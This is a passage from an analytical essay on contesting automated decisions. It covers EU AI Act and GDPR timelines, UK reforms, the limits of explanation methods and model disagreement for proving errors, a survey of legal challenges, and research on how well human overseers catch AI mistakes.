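| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, under the general rule |
| Duty to tell people about the system (Article 26(11)) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 (Article 111(2)) | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities (Article 111(2)) | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

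On the simplest reading, people have been able to demand explanations since August, but the duty to tell them that there is something to explain begins sixteen months after that. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), gives the August date, but it predates the Omnibus.

A company could reply that no listed system is legally "high-risk" yet, because Article 6, which classifies these systems, is in the postponed chapter. Article 6 also exempts some systems that pose little risk, so without it nobody can be sure which ones Article 86 covers. However, the list already exists, and Article 86 refers to it directly.

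Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. For systems in use before the high-risk rules start, the whole Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Omnibus moved this cut-off to match the new deadlines. Any system that has refused somebody this year was in use before December 2027, so Article 111(2), read literally, stops anyone from using Article 86 against its operators now.

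The exemption seems to cover the duty to explain decisions, because its wording applies to "this Regulation" and excludes only the Act's prohibitions. There is a reasonable argument for a narrower reading, since the exemption spares companies from rebuilding finished products and a bank can explain a decision without rebuilding anything. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the point.

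If a bank bought a credit-scoring system in 2025 and still uses the same design in 2032, its rejected applicants may never be able to rely on Article 86. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. People who apply for public benefits are better protected, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nothing about them changes.

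### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of the situations in which organisations may make them. Under the proposal, a lender could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. These changes would make it harder for a rejected applicant to argue that the lender should not have automated the decision, though supporters could say that they clarify the existing exceptions.

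The proposal would also let organisations refuse access requests when people abuse them for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies do receive requests meant mainly to pressure them in a dispute. But a company could also try to call it abuse when people want their data to fight a dismissal, as the Uber drivers did.

The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change to Article 22 from its draft in early 2026. The European Parliament must also agree to any final text. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected negotiations on the whole proposal to take at least two to three years, because it went well beyond technical corrections. The present Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

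### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| When solely automated decisions are allowed | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Almost any lawful ground, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Test for human involvement | Case law and regulators' guidelines | The Act asks whether a person was meaningfully involved |
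| Rights after a decision | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge; an authorising law may set different safeguards | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a challenge |
| Scores that another company relies on | Can count as decisions in themselves, after SCHUFA | British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but needn't follow it |

A British lender can now usually rely on its own legitimate interests to automate a refusal, provided they outweigh the customer's. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the customer consented. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

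The case for the change is that many automated decisions are useful and quick, and that companies can correct mistakes when customers complain. This works best for people who understand the notice and have time to complain. The lender used to have to justify its use of automation before making any decisions, but now the customer has to do more of the work afterwards.

The British definition of human involvement should help people whose cases get only a token review. An organisation judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far it reached the decision through *profiling*, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If a clerk always accepts a risk score, that review would probably not count as meaningful. But ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count, so the protection could become stronger or weaker without a new Act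 of Parliament.

The Act also limits access requests to what an organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This is sensible when somebody asks a large employer for every email that mentions them. But it could be a problem for a rejected applicant if the data behind a score is spread across several systems and the organisation decides that finding it would take too much effort.

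The London patient whose record falsely listed diabetes would gain little from the new safeguards, because a member of staff had saved the summary and an entry in a medical record may not count as a decision. He could still ask for his record and have the false diagnosis corrected, as he could before the Act.

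## Is an explanation enough to show that a decision was wrong?

European law entitles some rejected applicants to a true and intelligible explanation, but a lender can give a true explanation of a bad decision. If a lender writes "we refused you because you have been in your job for only six months", the applicant learns what the model relied on, but not whether six months is the right figure or whether it deserves so much weight. To argue that the refusal was wrong, the applicant also needs some idea of what "wrong" means when a decision rests on a prediction.

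### Two senses of a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define the term by separating what is true of a person, what their circumstances would justify, and what the organisation decided. Suppose the nurse who wanted to borrow $10,000 applies to a lender that approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. She has been in her job for six years, but the lender has recorded six months.

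| Symbol | Meaning | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| y | Whether she would in fact repay (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 |
| x | Her true circumstances | Six years in the job |
| x̃ | Her circumstances as the lender recorded them | Six months in the job |
| p(x) | The share of people in her true circumstances who would repay | 0.86 |
| p̂(x̃) | The model's estimate, based on the recorded data | 0.74 |
| τ | The lender's threshold | 0.80 |

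Her circumstances warrant a loan because p(x) is above τ. The lender refuses her because it uses p̂(x̃) instead, which is not above τ.

A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the person would have repaid. "Normative" refers here to the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, and doesn't imply that the aim is fair. A refusal is *epistemically contestable* if the person's true circumstances warranted a loan under the lender's threshold. The nurse's refusal is contestable in both senses.

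A lender can be right to refuse an applicant even if she would have repaid the loan. If only 77% of people in her circumstances repaid, the lender's own rule would justify refusing her, even if she were one of the 77%. If 86% repaid, her circumstances would warrant a loan, even if she was going to fall ill and default.

An applicant who is refused a loan can't prove that she would have repaid it, because the time for repayment hasn't come yet. Most arguments about loans are therefore about what the applicant's circumstances warrant. Even that is hard to establish, because nobody can directly observe the probability that someone in her circumstances would repay, and the lender has only its model's estimate of it.

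With these definitions, the nurse can test the lender's decision against the lender's own aims and threshold. That helps her in a negotiation, because she doesn't have to persuade the lender to change its policy. But she can't use them to argue that 80% is too strict, or that the lender's data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise such objections as legitimate but leave them aside.

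### What explanation methods can show

Computer scientists have developed several ways to explain a model's decision about one person. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the application that would have changed the result, such as "we would have approved you if you had been in your job for two years". *LIME* makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, which gives each item in the application a positive or negative weight. *Anchors* looks for a rule that settles the result for similar applications, such as "the model refuses anyone with less than a year in their job who wants more than $8,000".

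All three describe what the model does, so a person has to compare the description with common sense to find a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Their model refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Asking for a larger loan doesn't normally make someone a safer borrower, so the model has presumably made a mistake.

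But the mistake may be the acceptance at 1,382. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and this person's true chance is 60% for either amount. If the model estimates 75% for the smaller loan and 82% for the larger one, both estimates are too high, but the lender is still right to refuse the smaller loan. The counterfactual shows that the lender would be wrong to approve the larger one.

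A suspicious weight from LIME is even less able to show that a decision was wrong. If a model's estimate falls from 60% to 55% when it should rise, the model is wrong about the probabilities, but refusing everyone concerned may still be the right decision.

Anchors has a similar limit. In the same dataset, a simpler model refused all 83 training applicants who had certain current-account records and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues suppose that some applicants with long loans had enough savings to deserve approval, and they find ten such applicants among the 83. If their assumption is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but another applicant who meets the same two conditions may have no savings.

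Common sense can also be wrong. A very high income may come from volatile self-employment, which can make the borrower riskier than someone who earns less.

Most applicants wouldn't get even this much help. The model that favored the larger loan was deliberately overcomplicated. It was correct for about 68% of the applicants in its test, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%. The researchers also picked the refused applicant who was closest to approval. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such oddities, but it can still be wrong about the nurse without behaving strangely.

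### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: disagreement between equally good models, wrong data about the person, and relevant facts that the model didn't use.

Models disagree because developers make many choices that the data don't settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

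Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the nurse while 40 accept her. Her circumstances warrant only one answer, so at least 40 of the models must be wrong about her. More generally, the share of models that are wrong about a person is at least

θ = min(share that accept, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues present θ as a lower bound on the probability that the decision is contestable. It is a lower bound on how often the lender's way of building models gets her case wrong, but not on the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. We can't tell from the count alone whether the lender's model is mistaken, because if her circumstances warrant a refusal, the 40 accepting models are the ones that are wrong.

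The reason for the disagreement also matters. If all the estimates fall between 78% and 82%, the nurse is a borderline case, and the lender loses little by deciding either way. If they range from 50% to 95%, the lender knows very little about her and should find out more.

**Does disagreement justify a reversal?** The argument for reversing the refusal is that the lender has no good reason to prefer a model that refuses her to an equally good one that accepts her. But the same argument would justify refusing people whom the lender's model accepted and an equally good model would have refused. A lender that reversed only the refusals would in effect be lowering its threshold. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Suppose the lender approves 40 more people this way, of whom 30 repay and 10 default. It gains 30 units of profit and loses 40.

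Giving people the benefit of the doubt is easier to defend when the decision could cost them their liberty. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a policy of giving each prison inmate the lowest risk assigned by any of a set of similarly accurate models. It finds the policy effective against arbitrary predictions, but the prison will underestimate the risk of some inmates.

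Another response is to let the model decline to answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, reports that combining several models and abstaining on some cases reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. A doctor then has to judge those cases. This seems the most sensible approach for the nurse as well. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to review her application, but the reviewer needs other information to decide whether to approve it.

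The recidivism study found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement between two models that predicted admission to a selective American university. The models differed only in whether their training data covered one past year or two, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Scores ran from 1 to 10, so a small difference in the underlying estimate could change an applicant's score by a point. On average, the two scores were about 1.5 points apart.

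Lee and colleagues also tested whether the choice of model affected admissions. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). But the data are also compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean admitting about a quarter more applicants when officers saw the higher score.

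The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cut-off score. An applicant can't show that a rejection was arbitrary just by finding a second model that scores them higher when people weigh so much other evidence. That argument would be stronger against a bank clerk who confirms whatever the software recommends.

The nurse can't train 100 models, because she doesn't have the lender's data on past borrowers. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers supply a tool to measure how much the models disagree in each case. Its measure, the *conflict ratio*, is calculated the same way as θ and runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

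The result depends on which models count as equally good. In an experiment with US census data, Frohnapfel and colleagues' best model correctly predicted whether someone had a job for 77.6% of people. They counted any model within ten percentage points of that as equally good, so a model that was correct for only 68% of people could qualify. A lender could reasonably object that such a model is worse.

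A lender could also make disagreement between models look rarer than it is. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. When they trained every model on the same sample, the models behaved alike, so comparing them missed much of this uncertainty. Training 200 models on different random draws from the sample revealed far more of it. Anyone who relies on a conflict ratio therefore needs to know how the lender chose and trained the models.

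The proposed tool would go to the deployer, such as the bank, not to the applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues base it on the AI Act's accuracy rules, which won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and admit that checking every individual goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that applicants may already have a right to the figure under the GDPR. That seems doubtful because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other 99 models to the nurse.

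### Wrong records and overlooked facts

The nurse's best argument is that the lender used the wrong date. Suppose she proves that she has worked in her job for six years, and the lender reruns the same model with the correct figure. If the estimate rises from 74% to 83%, she qualifies for the loan by the lender's own model. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is right, and a lender that denied this would be admitting that it couldn't rely on the model for anyone else either.

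To show that the refusal was wrong, the loan applicant needs both the correct record and the new result. If the estimate rises only to 78%, the lender had the wrong date but the refusal still stands. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a wrong answer among the inputs to his COMPAS score, had no way to get a new score based on the correct answer.

The model may have no input for other relevant facts. Suppose the nurse has a letter confirming that she will be promoted next month. People in her circumstances who are about to be promoted may be much more likely to repay, but the lender has probably never collected data on promotions, so it can't rerun the model with that fact included. She has to persuade someone that the letter matters enough to change the decision.

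Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with a theorem that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender has the best possible model for whatever information it uses. The claim is true when the threshold is 50% but not for every threshold.

For example, suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 90%, and 200 applicants each have a 92% chance. The lender then learns which of them have permanent jobs. The 100 applicants with permanent jobs have a 99% chance of repaying, and the other 100 have an 85% chance.

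| | Without the new fact | With the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 200 | 100 |
| Approved but default | 16 | 1 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 0 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions | 16 | 86 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | 144 | 94 |

The new fact raises the number of wrong decisions from 16 to 86. But a 90% threshold makes sense for a lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan. If each lost good loan counts as 1 and each default as 9, the total cost falls from 144 to 94. So the argument for considering more evidence still holds if it is about the cost of mistakes rather than their number. The theorem makes this argument seem more reassuring for applicants than it is, because better information can lead a cautious lender to refuse many more people who would have repaid.

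The theorem also assumes that the lender has the new information about every applicant. People who challenge a refusal will mention a promotion but not a looming divorce. A lender that knows this can reasonably give a favourable fact less weight than it would if it had asked everyone the same question.

An overlooked fact is stronger evidence of an error when the decision is about something that has already happened. If software flags a student's essay as AI-written, she can produce handwritten notes or a document history showing that she wrote it over two weeks. This comes close to proving the software wrong, whereas a loan applicant's promotion only makes repayment more likely.

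### What a counterfactual can still do

Counterfactual explanations became popular partly because their inventors expected them to help people challenge decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people could use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The proposal appeals to companies with trade secrets because an organisation can produce these explanations without revealing how its model works.

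The strongest case for their view is an explanation that exposes bad data. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her mortgage had her debts been below 35% of her income, and they are actually 30%, she knows at once that something has gone wrong. But Huang and Grote point out that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. The bank could equally tell her that it would have approved a smaller mortgage, and she would never suspect the error. Huang and Grote recommend simply asking people to check the data on file.

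A counterfactual may also expose discrimination. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that the model would have offered them an interview if they had been white. The applicant then has good grounds to demand a review, even if a lack of experience also contributed to the rejection. This is consistent with the finding that explanations can't show a prediction to be wrong, because a discriminatory decision can be unlawful even when the prediction is accurate.

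But an employer is unlikely to volunteer this explanation, and the applicant may have to test several possibilities. The result might stay the same for a white woman or a Black man and change only for a white man. With three characteristics that could each take one other value, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up that vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. This explanation helps him because it shows him which fact to raise with the hospital, though he would need to know a fair amount about nutrition and his condition to make the connection.

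Much of the difference between the two papers comes from what they want evidence to justify. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation can justify reviewing a decision, and think the right one sometimes can, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an explanation can justify reversing the decision. An organisation that chooses a single explanation has little incentive to choose one that would justify either, so Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker.

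### A survey of 168 legal cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examines whether explanations or evidence made a difference when people brought formal challenges. He distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- *Opacity:* nobody tells the person why the decision went against them.
- *Explanation without evidence:* the person gets reasons but can't check them.
- *Evidence without a forum:* the person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
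- *A forum without standards:* there is an appeal, but the reviewers can decide however they like.
- *Standards without remedies:* the challenge succeeds, but the organisation doesn't correct the mistake.

Rules that require an explanation address opacity. Stewart argues that too little attention has gone to the next problem, which is having reasons but no way to check them, and proposes a right to test the system with altered inputs.

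Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 from legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and campaign groups' records. The cases cover employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, consumer finance and online platforms, mostly in the United States. He classified each by how much evidence the challengers obtained, how well the organisation had explained the decision, and the outcome. He counted a court victory, a settlement of at least $50,000, or a regulator's finding against the organisation as a success. Forty-eight cases were still unresolved.

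| Resolved cases | Successes with some access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 101 of 109 (93%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Detailed explanation | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial explanation | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| No explanation | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

The only challenge that succeeded without access was in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry. Explanations made no visible difference. Challengers with access nearly always succeeded, with or without a good explanation, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no access failed.

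The rows for explanations add up to 108 cases with access and 13 without, which doesn't match the main count. Stewart's list of individual cases gives a third set of figures, with 94 successes out of 101 with access and 1 out of 14 without. The text also describes disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, while the list records them as having had none. Counting those three as having had access would change the success rates to 90% with access and 9% without, so the pattern holds, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

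The larger problem is how Stewart measured access. In doubtful cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers made a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims are more likely to win for many reasons, so this rule would link access with winning to some extent even if access itself made no difference. He also classified every case alone. When he reclassified 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer on access 94% of the time, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree with him.

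A failed case may also lack evidence because it failed early. Of the 13 unsuccessful cases without access on Stewart's list, three ended when courts sent Uber or Lyft drivers to private arbitration, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Better evidence might not have changed these outcomes.

Stewart's six platform cases have the opposite problem. He records all six as having had full access to evidence, and says they failed because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But the two that reached the Supreme Court, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, arose from motions to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim, so it doesn't need to examine evidence about the algorithm. These cases therefore can't show what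 happens after full scrutiny of an algorithm. The Court also decided *Taamneh* under anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

Selection affects the whole survey, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people drop cases when the evidence turns out to be weak, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong. Some entries aren't challenges by affected people. One of these, the New York State Comptroller's audit of New York City's hiring law, appears twice, as a success under employment and again under public benefits.

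The finding about explanations is even weaker. Because more than nine in ten challengers with access succeeded, a good explanation could hardly improve their chances. Only 13 cases had no access, far too few to detect a modest effect. Explanations may also help mostly before a case begins, when people need to notice that something is wrong and persuade a lawyer to take their case. Stewart couldn't observe that, because people who never complained don't appear in the records.

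A more modest claim still holds, that an explanation seldom helps a challenge succeed when nobody can check it. The individual cases support this better than the percentages do. In Arkansas, the software gave one disabled client the wrong result, and the mistake came to light when the system's founder recalculated the result during a trial. An accurate explanation of how the software had classified the client would have repeated the mistake.

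## Do oversight rules rely on the wrong people to catch errors?

When affected people can't check an explanation, they depend on somebody else to find any mistakes. The EU's AI Act gives that job to a person the deployer chooses. If the nurse's bank used a high-risk system to refuse her loan, the overseer would be someone acting for the bank, who might have her file and the model's score but never speak to her.

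### The overseer in the AI Act

Article 14 deals with how the provider designs the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong
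- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

The deployer then appoints the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they need competence, training, authority and support, but that the deployer is free to organise its own resources. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may check per hour or sets the share of errors they should catch.

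Affected people have a small part in this. The deployer has to tell them that it is using a listed high-risk system, but it doesn't have to ask them whether its facts are right. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. These deployers are mainly public bodies, companies providing public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers. A private employer that screens job applicants doesn't have to do this assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the deployer lists the categories of people likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer and the arrangements for complaints, and sends the results to the regulator. The Commission's *Recital 96* page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, adds that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups. A welfare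 agency could therefore complete the assessment without talking to any claimants.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control, where a mistaken match can put an innocent person in jail. An innocent person's resemblance to the person being sought can also mislead both checkers.

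Like the duty to inform people, these duties start in December 2027 for the listed systems. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Green's critique

Green (2021) argued against relying on human overseers before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the supervising that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make it look acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. Agencies and vendors can also avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error. Something like this happened in London, where a health service representative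 blamed human error for the false diabetes diagnosis.

An imperfect reviewer can lead to more harm than no reviewer if the agency relies on the review to justify buying a worse system. Suppose an agency would accept a system that makes 100 harmful errors a year without any review. With a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, it feels safe buying a cheaper system that makes 200. The reviewer catches 80 of them and misses 120, so 20 more harmful errors get through than without review. Whether this happens in practice depends on how good reviewers are and how much their presence changes what agencies buy. The effect on purchasing is much harder to measure.

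Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then review the agency's case, and it could go ahead only with democratic approval.

That evidence is hard to produce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether staff have heard about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank could pass while its clerks confirmed everything the software recommended. The auditor could instead count how many of a system's errors overseers notice when they monitor it for a while. That takes specialists and money, and the auditor might have to repeat the test whenever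 the software or the staff changed. The result for one office also might not hold in another.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Researchers have run many such tests on doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources and could change their own answers. On average, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

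The physicians did less well at catching the system's mistakes. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these, including 15 of the 23 cases where the physician thought a cited source supported the AI and 2 of the 25 where the physician didn't. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

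An earlier experiment with mammograms had worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong this often, but rarer errors might be harder to catch, because radiologists would have more reason to trust the product.

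Two studies of pathologists' work seem to disagree about how often AI advice makes experts' judgments worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times, about 7%, and from wrong to right 29 times. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting an AI error in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%.

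Much of the second result is due to the model's accuracy, since it was wrong in only 120 of the readings. The pathologists were misled by 12 of those 120 errors, or about one in ten. A low rate of harm across all cases can therefore mean that the AI is accurate, that the people checking it are good at catching its errors, or both. Patients benefit either way, but only the share of the AI's errors that people catch is evidence that the oversight works.

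Article 26 relies on training, which doesn't seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, only that trained doctors could still be misled.

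Explanations haven't solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Clinicians are also more likely to defer to an output that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Michigan's consultants had recommended requiring a manager's approval only to disagree with the fraud program, which made it harder to correct the program's errors than to accept them.

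Some of this research probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. The studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it.

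Experts at work face pressures that a study may leave out, such as a queue of cases and a target for clearing it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Checking the work of an AI agent

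When AI carries out a whole task, such as searching several websites and reporting the answer, the person overseeing it has to review a long series of steps as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of oversight, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent everyday tasks and could follow a written log of what it did. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. On another task, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but there were only two.

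The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an organisation that judged the display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have considered it a clear success.

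These participants had an advantage over most overseers because many of their tasks were simple and they could look at the websites themselves. A caseworker who reads an agent's summary of a stranger's medical history has less to check it against.

### A trial in which oversight helped

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection. Social workers in the United States often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in one county with a sample of 4,681. For randomly chosen families, the team making the decision could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions.

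Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the algorithm, although the teams didn't investigate a larger share of families. They investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups appeared to shrink, but the reductions could be due to chance.

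Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the algorithm did better than either workers or the algorithm alone. The comparison with unaided workers is stronger because it comes from random assignment. The researchers had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because it did not decide by itself for any group of families, which would have been illegal and impractical.

Oversight worked better here than in the mammogram experiment partly because the workers knew that the score came from a family's past records, and they had information that the algorithm lacked, especially the details of the new report. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from searching old files and drew their attention to what had changed in the family. They also decided in teams of about five, so one person's lapse mattered less. The radiologists had the same image as the supposed AI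 and had to trust either its reading or their own.

This trial is close to what Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm. It measured whether children were better off but did not count how many of the algorithm's errors the workers caught. It also depended on researchers who could link the decisions to statewide hospital records. Families whom the county decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, and a child who needed a visit and didn't get one cannot complain.

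### What each verifier can see and change

The workers in the trial had good information, a reason to care about the result and the power to act. Most people who might catch an error lack at least one of these.

| | Can see | Can judge | Wants | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The result and perhaps their own record | The facts of their own life | A correct decision, or just a favourable one | Nothing directly, but can complain or appeal |
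| Professional | The output and the file, and sometimes the person | The subject, and the model's weaknesses if trained | To decide well and get through the work | The decision, if the employer allows it |
| Deployer | All its own cases and appeals | Patterns across cases, if it looks for them | Lower costs and few complaints | Staffing, thresholds and whether to use the system |
| Provider | The model, its test results and whatever deployers report | Technical faults | Satisfied customers | The model |
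| Regulator | What companies report and what it demands | Patterns across companies, if it has the expertise | To protect the public within its budget | Company practice, but seldom one person's result |

The best person to catch an error depends on the kind of error. When the lender recorded that the nurse had been in her job for six months instead of six years, she could have spotted the mistake immediately, while a clerk who saw "six months" in the file would have had no reason to doubt it. But neither she nor a clerk who sees one file at a time can tell whether the model treats short employment too harshly, because that requires looking at thousands of loans.

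The deployer is often best placed to catch errors, but it may not want to find them. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim and nobody notices, so it has little reason to give its doctors more than the one second per claim alleged at Cigna. A regulator has less reason to ignore errors but may not know where to find them, as with New York City's regulation of hiring tools.

The AI Act relies mostly on professionals to spot errors in individual cases. That makes sense for errors that anyone with the right training can spot from the file. It is much less useful when the file itself is wrong, unless the professional asks the person it describes.

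### Ten thousand decisions

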